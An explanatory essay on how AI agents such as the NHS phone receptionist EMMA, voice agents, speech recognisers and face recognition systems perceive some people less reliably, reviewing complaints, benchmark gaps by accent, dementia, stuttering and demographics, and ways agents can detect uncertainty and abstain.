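# How AI agents should act when their perception is unreliable for the person in front of them

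## What does it mean for an agent to perceive one person less reliably than another?

An AI agent that deals with the public has to perceive people before it can help them. Perception here means turning sound, images or other sensor data into a belief about what someone said, who is there or what is happening. For example, a telephone agent turns a voice into words, and a delivery robot uses camera data to form a belief that someone is standing on the kerb. Accent, disability, age and skin tone all affect how well this works, sometimes by a wide margin. Designers therefore have to decide what an agent should do when it perceives someone badly.

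### The complaints about EMMA

EMMA is a telephone agent that the company QuantumLoopAI supplies to family doctors' practices in Britain. It answers immediately, asks why the patient is calling, takes down details such as name and date of birth, and sends the practice a written request for staff to read. According to NDTV's *Meet EMMA*, citing a report in the Metro, it answers calls for nearly one million patients.

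In August 2026 Healthwatch Rotherham, the health and social care watchdog for a town in South Yorkshire, reported that patients at several surgeries could not make the AI receptionist EMMA understand them. Tech Times UK's *NHS AI Receptionist Can't Understand Yorkshire Accents* (2026) reports that its manager, Kym Gleeson, blamed broad Yorkshire accents that vary from place to place, and said some patients had gone to the surgery in person instead. One patient, who complained that "I could never get it to understand me," hung up without booking anything (Landymore, *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor*, 2026).

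The watchdog's finding also covered speech impediments. The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea* describes a woman with fragmented speech after a stroke who tried several times to book an appointment, failed, and registered with another practice. The surgery she left has since withdrawn the system. Healthwatch Doncaster's *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026) lists accent as the most common complaint across South Yorkshire. One patient there could not get her answers across in four calls, and at one surgery EMMA could not process a patient's postcode.

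QuantumLoopAI replied that it had trained EMMA on a wide range of accents and dialects, that EMMA transfers a call to reception when it cannot understand the patient, and that callers can ask for a member of staff at any time. The company also said that more than 90% of callers notice a better service. Surgeries disagree about whether to use such systems. A practice manager in Barnsley, where EMMA or a similar system has run longest, told Healthwatch Doncaster that the accent had caused real problems but that she would still do it again, while a surgery in Sheffield switched its system off.

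The complaints are good evidence that some callers could not get through, but poor evidence of how many. Healthwatch Rotherham's *August 2026* (2026) describes its method as "general feedback", gathered from 50 people about every kind of health service. Such feedback includes no recordings, call counts or comparisons between accents, so it cannot establish a failure rate for Yorkshire speech or whether the accent or the phone line caused a given call to fail. Healthwatch Doncaster itself warns that people mostly get in touch when something has gone wrong. A cancelled contract doesn't prove much about accents either, since Cellan-Jones's *Dear AI EMMA -You're fired!* reports that a surgery in West London also gave notice on its EMMA contract.

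If nine callers in ten notice an improvement, the company's average doesn't show whether the tenth is a different person each day or the same person every time. A surgery's statistics can also miss the worst calls. Healthwatch Doncaster describes a patient in serious pain whom the system could not understand. The patient was told to go to the emergency department and hung up in tears, and the surgery's reports count the call as answered.

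### Errors that come back

If an agent mishears a caller's postcode because a lorry is passing, that is a random error. Once the lorry has gone, the caller repeats the postcode and the agent gets it right. Person-dependent error is more frequent for some people than for others, and it recurs each time they use the system because its cause is tied to the caller.

In a hypothetical example, an agent takes calls from 1,000 people. It mishears 950 of them 5% of the time and the other 50, whose speech it handles poorly, 90% of the time. On the first attempt, it mishears about 48 callers from the large group and 45 from the small one, so a log of first attempts looks like random error spread across all callers. The agent then asks everyone it misheard to repeat themselves. After three attempts, it has most likely understood all 950 callers in the large group, but it still hasn't understood about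 36 of the other 50. Repetition fixes random error but barely helps when errors are concentrated in particular callers, because the chance of mishearing someone again depends on the agent's error rate for that caller, not its average across all callers.

The Doncaster patient who failed on four calls fits the second pattern, but one case isn't enough to confirm it. If a million people each called four times and 5% of calls failed purely by chance, about six people would fail every time. A cluster of such cases among people who share an accent is less likely to be due to chance.

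Part of the cause can also lie outside the voice. EMMA asked the woman who had had the stroke not to use her speakerphone, but she needed it because she could hold the handset with only one hand. Her stroke had therefore led to both altered speech and poorer sound, and both recurred on every call.

### Misperception and unfair judgement

Mishearing someone is different from hearing them correctly and treating them badly. STAMMA, the British charity for people who stammer, has published the account of a caller with a speech impediment who rang a GP surgery, heard laughter at the other end, hung up, and then put off seeing anyone for two weeks. The laughter was wrong whether or not the listener had understood the caller.

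Software can judge a person unfairly or misperceive them. An agent that transcribes an accented caller perfectly but ranks the request as less urgent because of the accent has judged unfairly. If it garbles the request and then ranks the garbled version by the rule it applies to everybody, it has misperceived. The caller may wait equally long in both cases, but the two failures need different repairs, since better speech recognition won't fix a prejudiced ranking and a fair ranking won't correct wrong words. One way to tell them apart is to replace the machine's transcript with a careful human one and run the rest of the process again. The disadvantage came from perception if it disappears, and from judgement if it remains.

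Some complaints about EMMA fit neither heading. In Healthwatch Rotherham's *You said, we did July 2026* (2026), someone reports that an elderly mother is shut out because she does not know how to use the system, which is a usability problem. Healthwatch Rotherham's *You said, we did August 2026* (2026) describes a man whose wife speaks Urdu but no English. When he tried the line himself, EMMA correctly identified his language as Urdu but told him it could currently speak only English. QuantumLoopAI advertises 17 languages besides English, and Healthwatch Doncaster found that language is one of the things each surgery controls, so a setting may well have been the obstacle.

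Other cases are hard to classify. South West Clinical Senate (2026), an advisory body in the National Health Service (NHS), quotes a patient who only wanted to order a prescription and said that, because of learning difficulties and speech issues, the AI "won't understand me like a real human". The system may have misheard the words, or heard them and failed to understand the request.

### Where the doubt gets lost

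When a caller speaks to an agent, the microphone turns the voice into a signal. A speech recogniser compares the signal with many possible strings of words and gives each a probability. Another component, now usually a language model, infers from the words what the caller wants and acts on that inference.

Doctors in Hull, East Yorkshire, use an AI note-taker called Heidi, and BBC's *How AI is transforming work for Bee Lady doctors* reports that it turned "Hull Royal Infirmary" into "Hull oil and firmly". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the recogniser gave the wrong transcript a probability of 0.40 and the right one 0.38. A downstream model that received both transcripts and their probabilities could easily have picked the one that names a hospital. If the recogniser passes on only its top transcript, the downstream model receives text that looks exactly like a high-confidence transcript.

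Let *x* be the sound, *w* a candidate for what the caller said, and *U(a, w)* the value of taking action *a* if the caller did say *w*. An agent that keeps the probabilities can choose the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum over all candidates of *P(w | x) · U(a, w)*. An agent that receives only the best candidate, *w\**, chooses whatever maximises *U(a, w\*)*, as though *P(w\* | x)* were 1, so it never has a reason to ask the caller a clarifying question.

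This shortcut does little harm to a caller whose best transcript has a probability of 0.98, but a lot to one whose best transcript has a probability of 0.40. A design choice that looks neutral therefore does the most harm to the people whose speech the recogniser transcribes least reliably. Image systems take the same shortcut when they reduce a similarity score between two faces to the word "match". Models that process speech directly, without a separate transcript, can still lose the uncertainty when they write something down.

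Once an error is written down, it also reaches the people who read it. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that Healthwatch England found wrong drug names and diagnoses in notes that software took for clinicians. Whoever opens the record later sees an ordinary drug name, with no sign of the error. The receptionist who reads a request from EMMA is in much the same position if the request contains only the words the system chose.

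### What the agent can do about it

An agent that is still unsure has six options, so it need not simply go ahead. The EMMA complaints include an example of nearly every option.

- Act: go ahead on the most probable reading, as EMMA does when it sends off the request.
- Ask: put a question to the person that settles what the agent could not perceive, also called a clarification. EMMA asks callers to spell words, at times in the alpha-bravo-charlie alphabet. Healthwatch Doncaster accepts the safety reason, since a misheard medicine name could lead to the wrong drug, but points out that most people cannot spell their own medication and that the request lands mainly on those with strong accents or names uncommon in English.
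- Switch channel: continue by another route, such as typing, a keypad, a document or a different sensor. Some telephone systems send the caller a link, which is no use to a person without a smartphone.
- Disclose: tell the person about the limit. Disclosure can accompany any other option.
- Defer: pass the decision to a human or to another system, as when EMMA transfers a call to reception.
- Decline: tell the person that the agent will not do the task. The Urdu speaker's household got disclosure and, in effect, a refusal, and could not get through to a receptionist.

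An agent abstains when it withholds an answer or action, whether by asking, deferring or declining. It practises self-limitation when it does less on its own where its measured reliability is lower. How well this works depends only partly on the agent's software. Healthwatch Doncaster found that each surgery sets how many times a caller must ask before reaching a person, which phrases trigger an immediate transfer, and what happens when a caller has no internet. Many surgeries did not know they could change these settings.

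### Three measures

To abstain at the right moments, an agent needs its stated confidence to match how often it is right. This match is called calibration. For example, if a system gives 100 transcripts a confidence of 80% each and 80 of them are correct, it is calibrated at that level.

Now suppose 80 of those transcripts come from callers with a familiar accent, and 72 are correct. The other 20 come from callers with an unfamiliar accent, and 8 are correct. The total is still 80 out of 100, but accuracy is 90% in the first group and 40% in the second. An agent that trusts the 80% figure will be wrong about the second group more often than right. Group calibration requires confidence to match accuracy within each group as well as overall.

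Coverage is the share of cases where the agent answers or acts instead of abstaining. If an agent takes 100 calls and abstains on 30, its coverage is 70%. Selective accuracy is its accuracy on the cases where it did not abstain. If it gets 63 of the other 70 calls right, its selective accuracy is 90%. Both figures can hide the same kind of split, as these invented numbers show.

| Callers | Calls | Acted on | Coverage | Right | Selective accuracy |
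|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar accent | 80 | 64 | 80% | 59 | 92% |
| Unfamiliar accent | 20 | 6 | 30% | 4 | 67% |
| All | 100 | 70 | 70% | 63 | 90% |

The agent in the table abstains far more often with callers in the second group, and it is still wrong more often when it does act. These callers therefore get less and worse service, which the headline figure of 90% does not show.

### Knowing before the call and finding out during it

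One way an agent, or the people who run it, can learn that it perceives someone poorly is from evidence gathered before the encounter, such as error rates for each accent. University of Sheffield's *Ey up, AI! Landmark study helps AI better understand accents and dialects* announces research of this type with ICS.AI, a company whose software answers calls to local councils. It also cites a survey in which 52% of UK residents, and 67% of those in Northern Ireland, were concerned that AI may struggle to understand them. Designers would still need error rates, because the survey measured only concern.

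Prior knowledge can also be about one person. Every surgery with a system like EMMA can keep a list of phone numbers that always go straight to a human, so the software doesn't have to detect that those callers have difficulty. Healthwatch Doncaster found that almost no patients know the list exists, and that at some surgeries they can join it only by email or online form.

The second way is to notice signs during the call, such as low confidence, a postcode that matches no address, or a caller who keeps correcting the agent or asks for a person. The two sources work best together. In the example of 1,000 callers, the agent hears 50 badly, so before anyone speaks there is a 5% chance that a given caller is one of them. After one failed attempt the chance is 49%, and after two it is about 94%. A third request to repeat would then fail roughly 85% of the time. An agent that knew the background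 rates would have good reason to try something else after the second failure, whereas one that treats the failures as unrelated will keep asking.

All of this assumes that the agent notices the failure. QuantumLoopAI promises to transfer callers whom EMMA cannot understand, but this helps only when EMMA detects that it has not understood. If EMMA mishears a caller and is confident in the result, nothing prompts a transfer, and the surgery receives the wrong words as a finished request.

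## Whom do current systems misperceive, and how often?

Controlled tests can show how often a system fails, which complaints such as those from Rotherham cannot. Researchers give a system the same tasks or sentences in different voices, or photographs of different groups of people, and compare the error rates. They have tested whole voice agents, the speech recognisers inside them and face recognition software. Many of the gaps in error rates between groups are large, and they vary greatly from one system to the next.

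### Accents in customer-service calls

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI on 278 customer-service tasks, such as exchanging an order, changing a flight and sorting out a phone plan. The agents were all released between December 2025 and February 2026. A language model played the customer, and a speech synthesiser gave it a voice. To pass, an agent had to leave the company's database in the right state, so changing the wrong order counted as a failure.

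The researchers changed one condition at a time on the 114 retail tasks. They ran the tasks with American accents and clean audio, then again with a range of accents and everything else the same.

| Agent | Success, American accents | Success, varied accents | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 45% | 44% | −1 |
| OpenAI | 71% | 60% | −11 |
| xAI | 48% | 30% | −18 |
| Average | 55% | 44% | −10 |

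(The average change is 10 points rather than 11 because of rounding.) On average, accents lowered scores more than background noise (4 points) or interruptions and other turn-taking problems (7 points) did.

An agent with a small performance gap between accents can still serve accented customers poorly. Google's agent did almost as well when the accents changed, but it completed only 44% of the tasks for accented customers, while OpenAI's completed 60%. On these figures, an accented caller would do better with OpenAI's agent, despite its larger gap.

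Ray and colleagues also reviewed 91 failed conversations from their wider tests. The main obstacle was authentication, the step where the customer proves who they are. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when customers spelled them out letter by letter. One such error can make the whole task fail, because the agent could do nothing else until authentication succeeded.

Ray and colleagues call these results "indicative rather than definitive" because the accents came from synthetic voices, which may exaggerate some features of a real accent and leave out others. Each simulated customer also had a single fixed voice, so a quirk of that voice could look like an effect of the accent. With only 114 tasks and a success rate near 40%, chance alone can move a score by about nine points either way. xAI's agent did better with accents, noise and interruptions combined (39%) than with accents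 alone (30%), which suggests that chance contributed to its 18-point drop. The results are better evidence that agents differ than for any exact figure.

### Dementia, stuttering and other differences in speech

*Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of synthetic voices by using recordings of 83 older Americans reading a fixed list of commands to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Thirty had normal cognition, 28 had mild cognitive impairment and 25 had dementia. The researchers ran the recordings through two sizes of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, rather than Alexa's own, and compared the results with human transcripts.

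Whisper's word error rate averaged about 12% for people with normal cognition, 14% for people with mild impairment and 32% for people with dementia. The difference between normal cognition and mild impairment could easily be due to chance. The higher rate for people with dementia remained after the researchers accounted for age, sex, race, education and experience with voice assistants.

The gap also depended on the request. It was widest for commands that control devices, such as turning off the bedroom light, and more or less disappeared for reminders. This may be partly because some device commands are very short ("Alexa, pause") and offer little context for recovering a misheard word.

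A quieter voice, more shimmer (small changes in loudness from one vibration of the vocal cords to the next) and a smaller share of silence in the recording all predicted more errors. The silence result is surprising because earlier studies linked dementia to more pausing. Cohn and colleagues suggest that speakers with dementia may have paused less after the word "Alexa". None of the three features is unique to dementia, so someone without a diagnosis may run into the same errors if their voice is quiet and unsteady. People with dementia who have strong voices may avoid them.

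Whisper's medium model made fewer errors than the small one for everyone, and the improvement was greatest for people with dementia. If the regression used standard coding, its coefficients imply that the gap in error rates between people with and without dementia was about 22 percentage points with the small model and about 6 with the medium one. Both models processed the same recordings, so the narrowing is due entirely to the change of model.

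These error rates probably understate the trouble people have at home. The participants read prepared sentences, and recognisers tend to do worse on spontaneous speech. The rates also exclude any speech that Alexa never recorded, and the analysis left out two people with dementia who had such difficulty with the wake word that Alexa recorded very few of their commands.

*Unheard in the Digital Age* (Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić, 2026), a review of research on atypical speech, cites a 2023 study by Lea and colleagues in which word error rates were as high as 49% for people with a severe stutter. The software in that study is now at least three years old. The review also reports that voice assistants cut off many people who stutter before they finish a command, which can leave an accurate transcript that lacks the end of the request.

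The evidence is thinner for children and for people with dysarthria, a motor disorder that makes speech slurred or weak. Cohn and colleagues cite studies that found lower accuracy for people with dysarthria, Down's syndrome or Parkinson's disease, and for children compared with young and middle-aged adults. They give no error rates for these groups, so the size of the gaps is unclear from this evidence.

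Second-language speakers also get uneven results. *Towards Fair ASR for Second Language Speakers using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (Swain, Maji and colleagues, 2026) tested Whisper and Seamless-M4T, a speech model from Meta, on English from 26 accent groups and found that word error rates varied widely between groups. *AfriVox* (Awobade, Sanni and colleagues) notes that standard benchmarks contain very little speech in African languages or in non-native French and English accents. If a system has no bad results for one of these accents, that may be only because nobody has tested it.

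Some newer speech recognisers combine sound with video of the speaker, so the speaker's face could also cause errors. Nachesa, Niculae and Gautam (2026) designed a test for this that pairs the same audio with different lip-synced faces and measures whether the transcript's accuracy changes.

### Black and white American speakers since 2020

According to Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić's summary of a well-known study by Koenecke and colleagues (2020), major speech recognition services had nearly twice the error rate on African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, as on Standard American English. Developers have moved on to new models in the six years since, so the study is good evidence about the software of its time but doesn't provide an error rate for an agent in use today.

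Later results are mixed. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) tested two systems, ZIPA and WhisperIPA, that transcribe speech sounds instead of words. ZIPA made significantly more errors on Black speakers than on white speakers. WhisperIPA showed no significant difference between those two groups, but it made more errors on Black speakers than on South Asian speakers. Both systems had similar error rates for men and women.

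Cohn and colleagues found no clear effect of race in their Alexa recordings either, but only seven of their 83 speakers were Black, so they could easily have missed one. These studies show that some speech software still has a racial gap, but they don't support applying the 2020 ratio to every system.

### Lower scores for the same words

Some accent gaps have little to do with mishearing. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports on a University of Washington study, published in November, of how models from Google and OpenAI score people in interviews and tests. The models gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers, even though everyone read the same script.

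Since the words were identical, the quality of the answers cannot explain the difference. Mishearing some speakers could explain part of it. The models' judgement is the more likely cause, because scripted speech is fairly easy to recognise and a few wrong words should rarely change the score for a whole answer. The human-transcript check described earlier could show which is responsible, provided the model received the audio along with the transcript. If judgement is the cause, asking the speaker to repeat an answer won't help.

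In other studies it is harder to tell whether worse answers come from misheard questions or from prejudice. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared the advice that speech models gave to people with six different accents. With LFM2-Audio, average helpfulness differed by 0.59 points between the best-served accent, Southern British, and the worst-served, Eastern European. With Qwen3-Omni, the gap was 0.14. The models were about equally polite to everyone, so a user would have had no obvious sign of worse treatment. The effect also depended on the method. When a language model picked the best and worst answers from each set, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English.

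Accent can also make almost no difference. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) tested audio models on multiple-choice questions spoken in several accents. One version of Mistral's Voxtral model scored between 78.75% and 80.5% with male and female voices in American, British and Indian English. Reversing the order of the answer options changed its score by up to 5.25 points, more than accent and sex did together.

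This result is compatible with the heavy losses in the retail calls. A model can miss a word in a multiple-choice question and still choose correctly, because the question gives it plenty of context. A surname, order number or postcode gives almost none, and one wrong character can end the task.

### False matches and missed matches in face recognition

A face recognition system scores how similar two photographs are and treats them as showing the same person if the score reaches a set threshold. A false match links photographs of two different people, and a missed match fails to link two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones, and most systems use a single threshold for everyone.

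The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) continually tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit. Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (last updated December 2025) reports that the leading algorithms are very accurate, but their error rates generally differ between demographic groups, and the gaps are much larger for false matches than for missed ones. False matches are more common for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the old and the very young, though NIST notes exceptions.

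One algorithm from Innovatrics falsely matched photographs of two different Nigerian women over 65 in about 1 in 72 comparisons. For Polish men aged 20 to 35, the rate was about 1 in 16,000. All the photographs in this test were good frontal portraits, so poor image quality does not explain the difference.

Even a very low false match rate matters when a system searches a large database, because every stored face is another chance of a false match. NIST illustrates this with a hypothetical database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. In the example, comparisons between two different women produce a false match once in 100,000 times, and comparisons between two different men once in 10 million. If staff search for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in the database, they can expect about 200 false matches for the women and 8 for the men.

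NIST's search test uses a database of about 350,000 people born in four regions. In one result NIST highlights, searches for East Asian women gave false alarms about 200 times as often as searches for Eastern European women. Some of that difference arises because the database contains more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women. NIST estimates the rate per comparison by dividing each group's false alarm rate by the number of women from that group in the database, which lowers the ratio to about 60. For West African women, the same correction raises a highlighted ratio from 19 to about 50, because the database contains few of them. NIST also highlights a result in which no group had more than three times the false alarm rate of Eastern European women.

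Missed matches depend far more on the photograph than false matches do. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* cites lighting that underexposes dark skin or overexposes fair skin, and cameras that nobody has adjusted for very tall or very short people. Better lighting or a second photograph can fix many of these errors. A better camera reduces false matches much less, which also occur in excellent photographs when an algorithm gives one group higher similarity scores than another. This can happen when the training data has too few pictures of the first group.

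NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) found that false match rates varied between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, and missed match rates mostly by factors below 3.

The two errors also harm people in different ways. A missed match might lock someone out of their own phone, but a second attempt can usually fix that, as NIST scientist Patrick Grother said when the 2019 results came out. A false match can let a stranger into somebody's account or put an innocent person on a list of suspects. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. When an agent confirms identity by face, members of a group with a high false match rate are less protected from impostors who resemble them, and they can't tell this from the encounter.

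In its search tests, NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity, so the figures do not measure the effect of skin tone. Its photographs come from visa applications and border crossings, and a camera on a doorbell or a robot will often produce worse images. NIST expects poor images to cause more missed matches but says their effect on gaps between groups in false matches depends on the algorithm. In the related task of estimating age from a face, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported shrinking gaps between groups in newly submitted algorithms.

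### Whether a gap belongs to the person or the system

The evidence suggests that the size of a gap between groups depends partly on the system. The same set of synthetic accents lowered one voice agent's score by 1 point and another's by 18. For people with dementia, the gap was much smaller when a larger version of the same recogniser was used on the same recordings.

In face recognition, the group with more false matches can differ between algorithms. Most algorithms in NIST's 2019 study made more false matches on East Asian faces, but a number of algorithms developed in China did not. NIST later noted that some Chinese algorithms made more false matches on European faces.

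*VIBE* (2026) reaches a similar result for accent bias in audio language models, measured by how much their answers change with the speaker's accent. The models were ranked on two collections of recordings with different speakers and sentences, and the rankings largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.76. This suggests that accent bias is a fairly stable property of a model, although the second collection had only 24 speakers and the changes in answers can come from judgement as well as mishearing.

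Training a speech recogniser on an accent does not always make it better at recognising that accent. *PAREDA* (2026) presents recorded research discussions that include speakers with Indian, Australian and Chinese accents, and adapts recognisers of several sizes to one accent at a time. The medium-sized model improved on all the accents, but the large model got worse at recognising Australian speech after training on it. The paper concludes that model size, technical vocabulary and filler words matter as much as accent.

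Still, many systems fail the same people, probably because their developers trained them on similar data. Some causes are also physical, since a quiet voice gives any microphone a weaker signal and dim light gives any camera less detail on dark skin. A gap in one system is therefore a good reason to look for the same gap in another, but it doesn't show how large the second gap will be.

The gap for a group is the system's error rate for that group minus its error rate for a comparison group on the same task. Cohn and colleagues found that this gap changed with the system and the task, since a larger model narrowed it and reminders nearly removed it. An operator who knows only a person's group, for example that a caller has an accent or a diagnosis, therefore does not know how large the gap is.

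An agent's competence is therefore "known to be degraded" only when someone has measured it for a specific system version, type of speaker or face, task and set of recording conditions. A hypothetical finding of this kind is "This version gets a third of postcodes wrong when callers from Barnsley use a mobile phone", whereas "AI struggles with accents" is too vague to act on. The measurement should include the error rate as well as the gap between groups, because an agent that serves everyone equally badly has no gap.

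Such knowledge also goes out of date. The τ-Voice figures suggest that if a shop replaced Google's agent with xAI's, its accented customers would go from almost no disadvantage to a large one. An update to the same product could similarly increase or reduce the disadvantage, so operators need to repeat the test whenever the software changes.

Until an agent itself has been tested on a group, we can only suspect that it performs worse for them. The complaints about EMMA are reason enough to suspect this for broad Yorkshire accents and to run a test, but not to send every caller with a Yorkshire accent to a slower queue, because some of them may have no trouble with the system. Even a measured gap is an average. Some people with dementia will get clean transcripts from a recogniser that averages one wrong word in three for the group, and some people who belong to no group with a known gap will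 get bad ones.

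## Can an agent tell that it is misperceiving someone?

An agent cannot tell from group averages whether it is perceiving a particular person correctly, so it needs evidence from the encounter itself. That evidence can come from confidence scores, a second model, tests for unfamiliar input, image-quality scores and the person's behaviour. All of these miss some errors, and they may miss the most for the people the agent already perceives worst.

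### The recogniser's own confidence

A modern speech recogniser writes its transcript in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and usually picks the most probable token. That token's probability serves as the recogniser's confidence in it.

A speech recogniser's confidence score measures how much more probable the model rates one token than the others, which depends on the voices in its training data. In parts of the southern United States, for example, people pronounce "pen" and "pin" alike. A recogniser trained mostly on people who pronounce them differently may transcribe a clearly spoken "pen" as "pin" with high confidence, and do so again when the caller repeats it. In some models that control robots, stated confidence is unrelated to correctness.

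In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) tested nine speech recognisers, including those of Amazon, Google and OpenAI, on 90 English recordings. They flagged every word whose confidence score fell below a threshold. Depending on the recogniser, only 41% to 55% of the flagged words were wrong, and the flags covered 36% to 64% of the errors. An agent would probably do worse, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each transcript when they already knew where the errors were.

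Confidence scores from different products are not comparable. Google's recogniser had an average confidence of 0.94 and a word error rate of 24%, while AssemblyAI's had an average confidence of 0.92 and an error rate of 6%. A developer who switches recognisers therefore needs a new confidence threshold.

Dropped words have no confidence score, so Kuhn and colleagues had to leave 7,489 of them out of their analysis. This gap matters most for people whom the software cuts off, including many who stutter. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of over 400 studies, that systems assume typical pauses when deciding whether a speaker has finished.

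Confidence is more useful over a whole conversation. In the tests by Kuhn and colleagues, transcripts with lower average confidence had more errors, with correlations between −0.42 and −0.88. An agent may therefore be able to tell that it is transcribing a call badly even if it can't tell which words are wrong. However, the recordings averaged 466 words, and someone booking an appointment may say only a few dozen. The study also did not compare groups of speakers, but it cites research suggesting that confidence becomes less reliable as accuracy falls, which would further disadvantage the speakers who are already misheard most.

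*Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (Huo, Zhang and Tang, 2025) tested a medium-sized version of Whisper on 400 sentences at 29 noise levels. As noise increased, Whisper made more errors, but its confidence at first stayed fairly well calibrated. It became poorly calibrated once the noise was roughly three to ten times as powerful as the speech. From that point on, 11% of all tokens were wrong despite a confidence above 0.7.

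The researchers then trained a small add-on to find tokens whose confidence was probably too high and lower it. The add-on divides a token's raw scores by a number greater than 1, called a temperature, which evens out the probabilities without changing which token ranks first. In heavy noise, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 8.6 to 3.6 percentage points. But it barely improved how well confidence separated right tokens from wrong ones. A confidence threshold that rejected about 28% of the right tokens would still accept about 28% of the wrong ones.

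These results concern noise and may not apply to accents. They are more relevant to people with quiet voices, because as the noise in a room increases, confidence becomes unreliable for a quiet speaker before it does for a loud one.

### Fluent text that nobody said

Speech recognisers can also invent text. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (*Careless Whisper*, 2024) tested OpenAI's transcription service in 2023 on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The transcripts contained phrases nobody had said in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% from the comparison group. About 38% of the invented phrases were harmful, for example because they added violence or false personal details.

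Whisper predicts each token partly from the text it has already written, so when a recording contains little speech, it can add a plausible sentence that nobody said. People with aphasia tend to pause for longer, so there are more chances for this error to occur in their transcripts. The invented sentences are fluent, so a reader has no reason to doubt them.

Those rates describe a service from 2023 and should not be applied to a current product, but the problem continued after that. Before Huo and colleagues could study Whisper's confidence, they had to remove obviously invented text from its output, using signs such as a low average probability or a high probability that nobody was speaking. Such filters need little computation, but they would miss fluent invented text with a normal average probability. An operator can test a newer recogniser by giving it recordings with long pauses and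 comparing the output with human transcripts.

### Agreement between models

An agent can run two speech recognisers on the same audio and treat any disagreement as a warning. This works well when their errors are independent. In that case, if each is wrong 5% of the time, both are wrong only 0.25% of the time, so a transcript they agree on is almost certainly right.

Different models often make related errors about the same person, because developers train them on similar data. Suppose two speech recognisers each get 40 of 100 postcodes wrong for callers with an unfamiliar accent. They make the same mistake on 30 postcodes, and each gets another 10 wrong that the other gets right. They agree on 80 postcodes, and 30 of those (38%) are wrong, although for other callers agreement meant the postcode was almost certainly right. Disagreement reveals only 10 of each recogniser's 40 errors.

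A second model helps more if it fails on different people than the first. Such models probably exist, because the voice agents in the τ-Voice tests lost very different amounts of accuracy with the same accents. An operator would have to look for one by comparing the models' errors on the same recordings, since models from different brands may have similar training data.

### Unfamiliar input

Another approach is to test whether the input resembles what the model was trained on. The model turns each recording into a list of numbers, and developers measure how far a new recording's list is from those of the training recordings. If it is further away than, say, 95% of familiar recordings, the agent treats the recording as unfamiliar and trusts the transcript less.

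An input's distance from the training data is only loosely related to error. A caller with a rare accent may be far from the training data and still get a perfect transcript, while the "pen" that sounds like "pin" is close to familiar speech but is transcribed incorrectly. Distance can also reflect the telephone line. According to Lin and colleagues, speech encodes words, accent, identity and emotion together, and telephone compression degrades women's speech more than men's. A test that flags poor sound could therefore unintentionally flag women more often.

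The recogniser's confidence doesn't reliably fall when input is unfamiliar. Developers can average several models or add randomness to one, but Kuhn and colleagues note that these methods also lose accuracy when the data changes. They add that high confidence on unfamiliar data may be an inherent limitation of neural networks. A distance test is therefore worth using alongside confidence, but an operator should check how often it flags callers whom the agent understands well. Otherwise people with unusual voices will face unnecessary questions on every call.

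### Image-quality scores

For face recognition, developers use software that scores a photograph before the comparison. If the score is low, the camera can take another picture or the system can use a different method. This helps only if low scores predict failed matches.

NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* tests how well image quality scores predict face recognition failures. Using border photographs, NIST sets 15 accurate algorithms so that they miss 1% of true matches, discards the photographs with the lowest quality scores, and measures how many misses remain. If the scores were perfect, discarding the lowest-scoring 1% would remove every miss. In practice, the photographs that fail do not always have low scores.

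Daon's *Ranked #1 for FATE by NIST* reports the company's August 2025 result, the best in its category. Discarding the lowest-scored 5% of photographs reduced missed matches from 1% to 0.30%. For 10,000 photographs, that means discarding 500, of which about 71 would have been missed and about 429 would have matched. About 29 misses would remain among the other 9,500.

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) got a worse result with Open Source Face Image Quality (OFIQ), a free tool developed by Germany's information security office. Biometric Update's *DHS study suggests OFIQ value ‘extremely limited’ for its biometrics use cases* reports that researchers tested the tool with 16 commercial face recognition systems. The systems accurately matched face images that OFIQ had scored as very poor, and filtering images by their scores did not substantially reduce errors. Taking another photo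 sometimes did not significantly improve quality.

Christoph Busch, a biometrics researcher who works on OFIQ, argues that the size of the dataset and the choice of systems make this result less relevant to the tool's users, and that OFIQ is the best performer in NIST's test (Biometric Update, *Face biometrics image quality assessment tool maturing as eu-LISA plans integration*). Both findings can be true, because a score may rank photographs better than other scores do and still be of little use when modern systems can match most of the bad ones. *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026) also links the scores' limits to better face recognition, and cites tests by UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, alongside those of NIST and DHS as evidence that poor scores do not always predict failure.

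A low score can also come from the person instead of the camera. *Face Image Sample Quality with OFIQ* (Busch, 2026) separates how faithfully an image records its source from the character of the source. For example, a scarred finger gives a poor fingerprint even on a perfect scanner. A second scan can help if the first was blurred, but someone with a scar will fail each time.

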